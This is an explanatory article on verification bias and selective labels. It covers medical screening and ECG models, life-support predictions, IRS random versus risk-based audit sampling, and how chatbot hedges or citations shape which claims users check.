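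Checking 84 of the 840 people who tested negative barely helps if doctors might have picked those 84 for any reason. The other 756 could still all be healthy or all be ill, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 8.4% to 96%. If a lottery had picked the same 84 people, the estimate would be about 70%. Finding 2 or 4 ill people among them instead of 3 would change it to 78% or 64%, so the estimate would still be rough, but far less uncertain.

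Researchers can assume a limit on how much the unchecked people differ from the checked ones, a middle option between making no assumption and using a lottery. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) expresses this limit as a number, Γ. Among people with the same recorded features, the odds of the outcome in unchecked cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in checked ones. In the example, 3 of the checked negatives are ill and 81 are not, so their odds of illness are 1 to 27. With Γ = 2, the odds for the 756 unchecked negatives are between 1 to 54 and 2 to 27, so between 14 and 52 of them are ill, and sensitivity is between 56% and 81%. With Γ = 1, the range shrinks to the Begg and Greenes estimate.

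The right Γ can't be determined from the data, so it has to be justified from outside knowledge. Mansouri's tests show how assuming too little difference can lead to wrong choices. The tests used loans with known outcomes, with about 55% of the outcomes hidden in 20 different ways, and compared three prediction models by their average error on the worst 5% or 10% of cases. With Γ = 1, the method picked a winner in all 120 comparisons and was wrong in 16. With Γ = 3, the value used to hide the outcomes, it picked the right winner in 37 of the 60 comparisons for the worst 5% and made no pick in the other 23.

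Mansouri also developed a rule for choosing which hidden outcomes to reveal. Revealing about 16% of them by this rule removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about one model's worst errors, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. But this comparison leaves out what a random audit shows about the unchecked cases. The 84 checks picked by lottery were useful mainly because they supported an estimate for the other 756 people, and Mansouri acknowledges that more can be identified when the randomization is known.

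Two tests can sometimes be compared even when outcomes are missing. Suppose a second test agrees with the first about everyone except 30 healthy people, whom the first wrongly flagged and the second clears. The second test is right about 30 more people, whatever is true of the 840 negatives. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) develops a much more general method for algorithms that make decisions about two groups. The method can sometimes show that an existing algorithm is needlessly inaccurate or unfair under every possible set of missing outcomes. It then constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. The result applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means making positive decisions at similar rates in both groups. The researchers are still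 working on applications to real data.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) instead estimates an upper bound on the error that selection causes. In simulations, the bound held on average when selection was modest and the samples were reasonably large. Strong selection and small samples can violate the method's assumptions, and those are the conditions in which a hospital would most need the bound.

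### Cancers that surface between screenings

Breast screening provides some evidence about its negative results without extra checks. Some women it clears later develop symptoms, and doctors diagnose the cancer before the next screening round. These *interval cancers* make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

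They were the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes.

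This design gives the AI some influence over whether anyone discovers its mistakes, because only one radiologist reads a mammogram with a low score. A record of cancers found at screening would therefore tend to make the AI look more accurate than it is. Counting interval cancers helps correct this, since a tumour can cause symptoms whatever score the mammogram got.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The detection rates in the first row below come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

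| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that AI didn't increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, which is what it was designed to test. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. That is good evidence against a large increase, but it doesn't establish a reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11 among more than 100,000 women.

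The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding them raises measured sensitivity without preventing any interval cancers. The position paper argues that this overdiagnosis is unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the next screening round would be stronger evidence, because fewer cancers should turn up then if the AI had merely found them earlier.

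Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of what screening missed. Some weren't there at the time, or weren't visible on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme, found no sign of cancer in 82 of them, and classified the other 37 as potentially missed. The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that screening missed but that cause no symptoms before the next round. Both problems affect both groups in MASAI, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either sensitivity figure alone.

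Interval cancers also don't show whether the AI or the radiologists made the mistake. In the study of different AI versions, which used Norwegian mammograms, about 45% of interval cancers had the highest possible score. In MASAI, a mammogram with that score would have gone to a second radiologist, but someone would still have had to recognize the tumour and call the woman back.

Doctors can look for missed cancers more directly by giving some women with negative mammograms an MRI. The ScreenTrustMRI trial did this for women whom an AI system rated as high-risk. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among those who had the scan than among those who didn't. The scans can reveal cancers that mammography missed in high-risk women, but they provide no evidence about cancers in women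 with low scores, which are the ones the AI itself would have missed.

A much larger trial began in England in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At MASAI's rates, these women would have more than 1,000 interval cancers, enough for a far more precise comparison.

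### Heart tests and the patients who never had them

Later events can also reveal what an emergency department missed. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it by catheterization, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries, but they do this for only a few patients. In the study's US hospital data, 2,437 emergency visits led to catheterization, while 65,854 led to neither catheterization nor a stress test.

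The researchers trained three models on the catheterized patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 on catheterized patients. For the untested patients, the researchers checked who had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within 30 days. The AUROCs there were between 0.381 and 0.478, which means the models tended to give lower risk scores to patients who had an event than to those who didn't.

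Suppose 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG and 1,000 have a normal one. Doctors give the definitive test to most of the first group but to only 60 people in the second, all with severe chest pain. Most of those 60 turn out to be ill.

| | Abnormal ECG | Normal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, among tested patients | 300 of 600 (50%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Ill, among untested patients | 40 of 400 (10%) | 5 of 940 (0.5%) |
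| Ill, among all patients | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

A model trained only on tested patients, with ECGs as its only input, will correctly associate a normal ECG with a higher risk among those patients. Among everyone else, a normal ECG means a lower risk. The model has no data on the chest pain that explains why those 60 people were tested.

The outcome changed as well as the patients, so the drop from 0.740 or more to below 0.5 doesn't measure this effect alone. A second experiment avoids that problem by comparing models on the same untested US patients and the same outcome. Schubert and colleagues trained separate models on different types of acute coronary syndrome, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, China. A model trained on heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often leave clear signs on an ECG, scored 0.709. One trained on unstable angina, which can occur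 with a normal ECG, scored 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest unstable-angina scores, 34.3% had a major cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

Selective testing seems to explain a large part of the reversal, but perhaps not all of it. The unstable-angina model also scored 0.402, below 0.5, for major cardiac events among the catheterized US patients, all of whom had been tested.

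Weighting the tested patients works here only if the weights use the doctors' reasons for testing. In a simulation where 70% of cases left no trace on the ECG, a model trained on tested patients scored 0.378 on untested ones. Weighting patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the ECG alone, left the score at 0.378. Everyone with the same ECG gets the same weight, so the share of ill people among tested patients with that ECG doesn't change. Weights that also used the doctors' extra information raised the score to 0.638. So did training only on the kind of disease an ECG can detect. That method requires records that separate the types of disease, but not the doctors' reasons for testing each patient.

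### Marks that draw readers away

A prediction can also influence what people find within a single image. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist to examine. In 2012, Trafton Drew and colleagues tested the effect of such marks with an artificial search task. People looked at less of the image when marks were present, and if a mark was in the wrong place, they were more likely to miss a target elsewhere. *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, quotes Drew as saying that the benefit for marked targets was "roughly balanced by the cost of unmarked targets".

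In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) examined whether the reliability of the marks matters. They analyzed data from 163 people who looked for a rotated T among rotated Ls on a background designed to resemble breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every image with a T. The circle surrounded the T in 75% of those images for one group and 25% for the other.

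| | No marks | Marks 25% right | Marks 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, when the mark was on the target | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found, when the mark was elsewhere | – | 62% | 42% |
| Found, all targets | 63% | 67% | 78% |

Reliable marks helped overall, but they also made people miss more of the unmarked targets. The less reliable marks didn't have this effect, apparently because people kept searching.

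This matters for judging the software as well as the reader. Suppose a hospital calculates the software's sensitivity using only the targets that readers found. Out of 100 targets, the reliable marks point to 75. Readers find about 67 of those and about 10 of the other 25. The software marked 67 of the 77 targets they found, so its sensitivity appears to be about 87% when it is actually 75%. The estimate would have been right if readers had found marked and unmarked targets at the same rate.

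Most of the participants were recruited online and searched for letters, so the exact figures may not apply to radiologists. But Moher and colleagues argue that radiologists search images in the same basic way as untrained people, and that artificial images let researchers control features such as how much items stand out and how often targets appear.

One remedy is to let people search first. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that showing marks from the start may change the radiologist's usual search, which stays intact if the marks appear only after the radiologist's own reading. Drew and colleagues later tried showing each mark only after the reader clicked on that part of the image (AuntMinnie, *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*).

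Withholding doubtful predictions can also influence decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the AI deferred to the clinician, who should make their own assessment, recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw that message left more patients without a treatment they needed than clinicians working without AI did.

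### Predictions that end treatment

A radiologist can return to an old scan and look for a missed tumour, but after a cardiac arrest, acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. Many patients who survive the arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they expect no recovery and withdraw it, the patient dies, which appears to confirm the prediction even if the patient would have woken up.

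Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients won't recover, but 20 of them would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors stop treatment for all of them, all 100 patients die, and the model looks perfectly accurate in the hospital's records. If engineers then retrain it on those records, it will become more confident about such patients. This is worse than having no outcomes for those 20 patients, because the records appear to confirm predictions that were wrong.

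In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. They treated the outcomes of 1,429 as unknowable because doctors had limited treatment or because something else, such as organ failure or a second arrest, had intervened. Of the remaining 1,068 patients, 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive.

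The recovery rate is 68% among patients with known outcomes, but 29% if every unknown outcome is counted as a failure. With no assumptions, the share who would have recovered with continued treatment is between 29% and 86%. The width of that range, 57 percentage points, is again the share of missing outcomes.

To narrow it, the researchers used medical experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Three to five experts reviewed each of the 1,429 cases. The researchers then compared models that gave these estimates different amounts of influence during training.

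| | AUROC, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 41 percentage points |
| Trained to follow experts closely | 0.884 | 5 percentage points |

The two models rank patients with known outcomes equally well, so a hospital choosing between them by AUROC would have no reason to prefer either. Yet they give completely different predictions for the patients whose treatment ended early. Following the experts made the predicted probabilities much less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

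The experts' estimates can't show which model is right about the other patients. Doctors probably withdrew treatment from patients with worse prospects, so a model trained only on the rest is likely to be too optimistic about those patients. But the experts are also doctors and may share the pessimism of those who made the decisions. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as expert belief, not as the truth.

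Choosing by lottery which patients stay on life support would provide better evidence, but it would be hard to justify ethically. A partial substitute is to use the fact that some doctors withdraw treatment sooner than others, as earlier research on selective labels has done with this kind of variation. If similar patients happen to reach a hospital that waits longer, their outcomes are evidence about patients whose treatment ended sooner elsewhere. This method can't help with patients from whom every hospital would withdraw treatment, because their propensity for continued treatment is zero.

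## Tax audits: keeping a random sample beside the model's choices

A tax agency can choose whom to audit by lottery, which a hospital can't easily do when deciding which patients stay on life support. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs random audits every year, alongside a larger number that it chooses in order to recover money.

### Two kinds of audit

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study carried out with the IRS, describes two kinds of audit. Operational audits aim to collect unpaid tax. A risk score helps select the returns, and the auditor usually looks only at specific issues. Research audits, part of the National Research Program, cover a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, and auditors go through each return almost line by line. The IRS uses these audits to estimate how much individuals underreport.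 Underreporting by individuals is the largest part of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time.

The IRS stratifies the random sample by sorting returns into groups by income and the tax credits claimed, then drawing at random within each group. It samples some groups much more heavily than others. In 2014, about one research audit in ten went to somebody with an income of at least $1 million. The average correction that year was $5,024 per audited return, but $1,218 after weighting the returns to represent all taxpayers. A random audit can therefore give returns different chances of selection, as long as every chance is known and above zero.

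The risk score, called the Discriminant Function, uses the entries on a return to estimate how likely an audit is to lead to a significant correction. The IRS trains it on the research audits and excludes the operational ones from both the training data and its estimate of underreporting.

A scoring model trained on the returns it selected for audit would have few examples of returns it wrongly rated as low-risk. A lender's model trained on approved applicants has the same problem. The research programme audits some of those low-rated returns regardless of their score. Operational audits are also narrow in scope. If an auditor checks only a travel deduction, the rest of the return remains unverified, and a model that treated the rest as correct would learn to overlook any errors there.

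Keeping the two systems apart means that operational audits contribute nothing to the estimate and many research audits recover no unpaid tax. Henderson and colleagues wanted to know whether one set of audits could both find as much underpayment as possible and estimate its average across the whole population without bias.

### Auditing by risk without distorting the total

These aims are compatible up to a point, as a small example shows. Suppose 1,000 people file returns and the agency can audit 50 of them. A risk score puts 100 filers in a high-risk group, where half underpay by $10,000 each, and 900 in a low-risk group, where one in ten underpays by $2,000. The total underpayment is $500,000 + $180,000 = $680,000.

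The agency randomly draws 40 of the 100 high-risk returns and 10 of the 900 low-risk returns. On average, the high-risk audits find $200,000 and the low-risk audits find $2,000. Multiplying the plain average of $4,040 per audit by 1,000 people would give about $4 million, six times the true total. Because the agency set the propensities, it can apply inverse propensity weighting without estimating them. Each dollar found in the high-risk group counts 100/40 = 2.5 times, and each dollar found in the low-risk group counts 900/10 = 90 times. The weighted estimate averages 2.5 × $200,000 + 90 × $2,000 = $680,000, the true total.

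The same calculation for other ways of dividing the 50 audits gives these results:

| High-risk audits | Low-risk audits | Weight on low-risk results | Average money found | Average estimate | Standard deviation of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 20 | $34,000 | $680,000 | $233,000 |
| 25 | 25 | 36 | $130,000 | $680,000 | $138,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 90 | $202,000 | $680,000 | $181,000 |
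| 49 | 1 | 900 | $245,200 | $680,000 | $542,000 |
| 50 | 0 | – | $250,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |

The first row gives everybody the same chance of an audit. Moving to an even split finds more money and makes the estimate more precise, because underpayment varies much more among high-risk returns and five audits are too few to measure it. After that, moving more audits to high-risk returns finds more money but makes the estimate less precise. With a single low-risk audit, there is a nine in ten chance that the auditor finds nothing and the estimate is around $500,000. Otherwise, the auditor finds $2,000, which is multiplied by 900, and the estimate jumps to around $2.3 million. These estimates average out to the right answer, but none of them is close to it.

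In the last row, low-risk returns have no chance of an audit. The estimate has the smallest standard deviation in the table, but it is $180,000 too low on average, and nothing in the audit results would reveal the missing amount.

### Sampling in proportion to risk

Henderson and colleagues' method, *adaptive bin sampling*, applies this idea to thousands of returns with different risk scores. Each year it works as follows:

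1. A model predicts how much an audit of each return would recover.
2. The agency audits the returns with the highest predictions. In the two settings that the researchers highlight, these take up 80% of the budget.
3. A formula converts the predictions for the other returns into risk weights. An adjustable number in the formula controls how strongly the weights favour risky returns.
4. The program groups returns with similar weights into bins.
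5. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin with a probability proportional to the bin's average weight, then picks a return from that bin with equal chances.

If the program makes *m* random picks, and each pick has a probability *π* of coming from a bin of *N* returns, every return in that bin has a propensity of *mπ*/*N*. The returns audited in step 2 have a propensity of 1, so they represent only themselves, and the random picks represent the rest. The agency can also set a minimum probability for each bin, which prevents the extreme weights in the fourth row of the example.

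The estimate can be unbiased even if the predictions are inaccurate, because each return's probability of being audited is still known. A bad model would send auditors to the wrong returns and make the estimate noisier.

### The experiment with the IRS

The researchers tested this method on research audits from 2006 to 2014. The IRS had already audited every return in the data, so the researchers could treat the sample as a complete population with known answers. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from about 11,000. It received the audit results after a delay, so the first two years' choices were random. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it used 500 entries from each return. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of the data.

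They compared adaptive bin sampling with three other ways to choose:

- **Greedy selection** audits the 600 returns with the highest predictions.
- **A small random share** means that each pick has a 10% chance of being random and otherwise goes to the highest remaining prediction. About 60 of the 600 audits are random.
- **Optimistic selection** adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. The bonus is larger when the trees in the forest disagree more about a return.

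For these three, the model estimated average underpayment by predicting the result for every return, audited or not. The researchers also estimated it from only the 60 or so random picks. In the table, bias is the average percentage error across the repeated simulations, and the standard deviation shows how much the estimate varied between them. An audit counts as "no change" if it found less than $200.

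| Method | Underpayment found | Bias | Standard deviation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| 10% random, model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from random picks only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
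| Adaptive bins, favouring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The last four estimates are unbiased in theory, and the researchers attribute the 4.3% to the tiny number of random picks.

Making about one audit in ten random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. The money found fell by about 5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. A few random audits help so much because they fall mostly on ordinary returns, which greedy selection tends to neglect but which strongly influence the population average. For comparison, the IRS put underreporting by individuals at $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. An error of 16.4% in that figure would be about $46 billion, and 6.1% would be about $17 billion.

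Optimistic selection barely reduced the bias, although it favors uncertain returns. It still picks from the top of a list, so returns below the cut-off have no chance of an audit that year. Its bonus for uncertainty also led to more audits of people with high incomes without recovering more money. Prediction errors are larger for these people, and disagreement among the trees doesn't show whether more data would reduce those errors or the amounts would still be hard to predict.

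Greedy selection found the most money, although in the example of the two films a greedy policy stopped testing one of them. The researchers suggest that it still audited a variety of people because its predictions were noisy and the returns changed from year to year. It also started with two years of random audits. They warn that it may explore too little in a larger population.

### Is an unbiased estimate worth the noise?

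Adaptive bin sampling offers a better trade-off between precision and money found than a simple random share does. Reducing the standard deviation of the random-picks estimate from 37.4% to 20.6% required making 40% of the audits random, which lowered the money found to $33.1 million. The more precise version of adaptive bin sampling had a standard deviation of 24.5% and found $40.5 million.

Its estimate was still usually further from the truth than the model's. The typical error, counting both bias and noise, was 26.8% for the more precise adaptive bins, 21.5% for greedy selection and 10.5% for the model trained with 10% random picks. On these figures, an agency that wants the most accurate number for a single year should choose the last method.

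Henderson and colleagues answer that many public agencies need a guarantee of unbiasedness, and that US government guidance has required "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments. Averaging over several years also reduces noise but not a constant bias. This gives adaptive bins only limited support here, because they would need about 15 years of averaging to overtake the model trained with 10% random picks, assuming that errors were independent from year to year and the biases stayed the same.

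A better argument is that an agency can't measure the model's bias in normal use. The researchers knew the bias was 6.1% and not 16.4% only because they had the results for every return. With adaptive bins, the agency can estimate the likely error from the audits because it knows each return's chance of selection, and it can reduce that error by doing more audits. A sensible compromise might be to use the model's estimate for speed and check it against the weighted estimate, although with only 600 audits a year the check would detect only large errors.

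In the same experiment, a greedy random forest trained only on random audits found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than one that also learned from the returns it had selected. This suggests that the IRS could improve its risk score by adding operational audits to the training data, but Henderson and colleagues warn that doing so could worsen biases without careful correction. Their simulation also avoided one practical difficulty, because every selected return had received a full research audit rather than a narrower operational one.

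### Errors that auditors miss

All these figures treat the auditor's correction as the true underpayment, but auditors overlook things. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the research audits for 2014–2016 implied that individuals underreported $145 billion a year in tax. The IRS's statistical adjustment for differences in auditors' skill and experience raised the estimate to $278 billion. For income from people's own unincorporated businesses, the adjustment raised it from $34 billion to $80 billion.

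Random selection makes the audited returns representative, but it doesn't make the audits accurate. The adjustment may also be too low if every auditor misses some kinds of evasion, or too high if auditors wrongly report errors. In one trial, the IRS had ordinary research auditors and specialists in very wealthy taxpayers review the same returns, all with incomes above $30 million. The specialists generally identified different potential problems, which the ordinary auditors would not have found by reviewing a larger random sample.

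### The burden on people who paid what they owed

The main objection to random audits is that they burden people the agency has no particular reason to suspect. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers within the IRS, describes these taxpayers as "guinea pigs" for improving the agency's work. They lose time, may have to pay a representative, and may suffer stress or damage to their reputation. Witnesses at a 1995 congressional hearing raised similar complaints about an earlier version of the programme.

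Random audits reach a small but not trivial number of people who owe nothing more. Between 47% and 56% of the research audits in Henderson and colleagues' data led to no change, depending on the year. At those rates, a sample of 4,000 would include around 2,000 such people, out of more than 140 million who file.

Targeted audits burden compliant people too. Greedy selection had a no-change rate of 36.5% in the experiment, and making a tenth of the audits random added only about 11 no-change audits in every 600. Random audits can also spare other people, because a score trained on them helps the IRS avoid auditing returns that are probably correct. Sampling in proportion to risk reduces the burden further by drawing fewer low-risk people, though each one then gets more weight in the estimate.

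The IRS can also make the audits less intrusive. *Tax Administration*, a 2003 GAO report, found that the agency had closed some cases in the random sample without contacting the taxpayer, or after only a limited audit. Another proposal, raised at the 1995 hearing, was to compensate the people selected. This seems the most direct answer to the complaint that a few people bear the burden of research that benefits everyone, and it would keep the sample random.

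Some people also defend random audits as a deterrent. If a group of taxpayers learned that the IRS would never audit them, some might stop paying what they owe. Henderson and colleagues consider this a possible advantage of giving everyone some chance of selection, but they note that evidence on whether audits deter evasion is mixed. Their experiment didn't test this.

### A smaller sample, partly chosen by AI

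The IRS has sharply cut the number of research audits since the period that Henderson and colleagues studied. GAO reports about 45,000 for tax year 2001 and 14,200 for 2015, but only 3,400 for 2016 and 4,000 for 2021. Officials expected the number to stay at 4,000. With the same design, a cut from 14,200 to 4,000 would nearly double the standard error of an estimate. The sample shrank even more for some groups. It used to include more than 2,500 people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500.

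AI now helps to choose the research sample as well. For tax year 2019, the IRS drew 4,000 returns in the traditional way and another 4,000 using models that predict the risk and amount of underpayment. It has used only the new method since then. For 2021, the sample had two parts:

- **1,500 returns** came from random draws within groups, with every return having some chance of selection. The groups depended partly on how much a return might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error.
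- **2,500 returns** came from those the models rated more likely to produce a large tax change.

This resembles adaptive bin sampling, since most of the budget goes to people with high predictions and a smaller part goes to a random sample of everyone. But the IRS learns about people with low predictions mainly from the 1,500 random audits, about a tenth as many as it used to conduct. It hopes to make up for the smaller sample by combining research audits with operational ones. That would bring back the selection problem that the research programme was meant to avoid, unless the IRS can correct for how it chose the operational audits.

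By August 2025, the IRS had documented how its sampling models work, according to GAO's follow-up to its 2024 report. But work on a process for validating them was on hold, and the plan for evaluating the new sample was incomplete.

The IRS also uses AI to choose operational audits. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 43 uses of AI for tax compliance and fraud detection in June 2025, 18 of them in operation. In most cases, the software produces a risk score or recommendation, and an official decides whether to go ahead.

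The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed three AI projects that look for patterns in current tax returns without learning from past audit results. Earlier choices of whom to audit therefore do not directly shape the models through their training data, but the models also have no information on which unusual returns turned out to be wrong. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommends using audit results to refine the models, and the IRS agreed. If those results come only from returns that the models selected, they would create a feedback loop. TIGTA also found that the IRS had no process for checking whether the models worked better than its earlier methods.

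Both kinds of audit need enough auditors. IRS officials told GAO that staff cuts in 2025 would mean fewer audits, which could leave too little data to train new models or retrain old ones when tax law changes. The latest official projection of the tax gap, published by the IRS (2024), was $696 billion for tax year 2022. Barry Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the update due in autumn 2025 still hasn't appeared, and that the existing projections for individuals rely on random audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

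## Chatbot answers: which claims people decide to check

The IRS can compare its targeted audits with a random sample, but chatbot users choose for themselves which claims to check. They might search the web, open a cited page or ask somebody who knows the subject. If a company estimates its chatbot's error rate from the mistakes that users find, the estimate depends partly on which claims they chose to check. This is the same verification bias that occurs in medical testing, except that the answer's wording, citations and displayed confidence influence what gets checked, instead of a test result.

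### How selective checking changes an error rate

Suppose that every check gives the correct verdict. The error rate that users measure is then

error rate among checked claims = true error rate + covariance(false, checked) / share checked.

The covariance is the share of all claims that are both false and checked, minus the share expected if checking were independent of falsehood. If 12% of claims are false and users check 10% of claims, the expected share is 1.2%.

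The error rate among checked claims is the share of all claims that are both false and checked, divided by the share checked. By the definition of covariance, the numerator equals (true error rate × share checked) + the covariance between being false and being checked. Dividing by the share checked gives true error rate + (covariance ÷ share checked).

If the covariance is zero, users therefore measure the right error rate on average, even if they check very few claims. The measured rate is too high if they tend to check false claims and too low if they tend to check true ones.

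Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, and 120 are false. In one version, it hedges 100 claims with phrases such as "I'm not certain, but", and 30 of those are false. Users check half of the hedged claims and 1% of the rest. In another version, the chatbot drops the hedges and displays citations on its 200 safest claims, 4 of which are false. Users check half of the cited claims and 2% of the rest. The table gives the expected numbers.

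| | Claims | False | Checked | Checked and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version with hedges** | | | | |
| Hedged | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Not hedged | 900 | 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 59 | 15.9 |
| **Version with citations** | | | | |
| Cited | 200 | 4 | 100 | 2 |
| Not cited | 800 | 116 | 16 | 2.3 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 116 | 4.3 |

With hedges, 15.9 of every 59 claims that users check are wrong, so they measure an error rate of 27%, which is 15 points above the true 12%. That gap equals the covariance between error and checking, 1.59% − (12% × 5.9%) = 0.88%, divided by the 5.9% of claims that users check. With citations, the covariance is −0.96%, and users measure an error rate of about 4%.

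A company that replaced the hedges with citations would see its measured error rate fall from 27% to 4% even though no answer had changed, and it could easily conclude that the citations had made the chatbot more accurate. The hedged version looks worse but is more useful for catching mistakes. Its users find about 16 false claims with 59 checks, while users of the version with citations find about 4 with 116.

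Inverse propensity weighting would correct both figures if the company knew how often users check each kind of claim. With hedges, each false claim that users find would count twice if it was hedged and 100 times if it wasn't, giving (15 × 2) + (0.9 × 100) = 120 false claims. But the estimate would be very unstable because it relies on only nine checks of unhedged claims. If users found the expected 15 hedged errors, the estimated error rate would be 3% with no errors in those nine checks, 13% with one and 23% with two.

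A random audit of 59 claims would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the weighted estimate from the same number of checks. The weights would also fail if users could tell which hedged claims were doubtful and checked those, just as the medical correction fails when doctors act on unrecorded symptoms.

### Displays that change how often people check

The checking rates in the example are invented, but experiments show that the way an answer is presented can change how often people check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI. The AI's answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and half were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or use a Google search panel on the same page.

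Each participant saw one of four displays, all with the same answer text. The first had no information about uncertainty, and the second had a single score for the whole answer. The third divided the answer into a diagram of a main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth shaded individual words in red according to the model's uncertainty when it generated them.

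| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Gave the right answer | Change in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | – |
| One score | 66% | 62% | Not significant |
| Score for each reasoning step | 67% | 65% | Fewer link clicks and searches |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% | Not significant |

Scores for each reasoning step reduced the estimated chance of clicking a link from 56% to 32%, an odds ratio of 0.42. They reduced the chance of a web search from 34% to 25%, with a reported odds ratio of 0.81. Those search percentages imply an odds ratio of about 0.63, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Participants with this display were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer and saw less need to look elsewhere.

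The display reduced checking unevenly. People who saw scores for each step made roughly twice as many checks on wrong answers as on right ones, so checking and error had a positive covariance in real behaviour. The paper's text and table give different percentages, but the ratio is similar in both. Since half the answers were wrong, about two-thirds of the checked answers would be wrong. If a chatbot were wrong 12% of the time and its users followed the same pattern, they would measure an error rate of 21% among the answers they checked.

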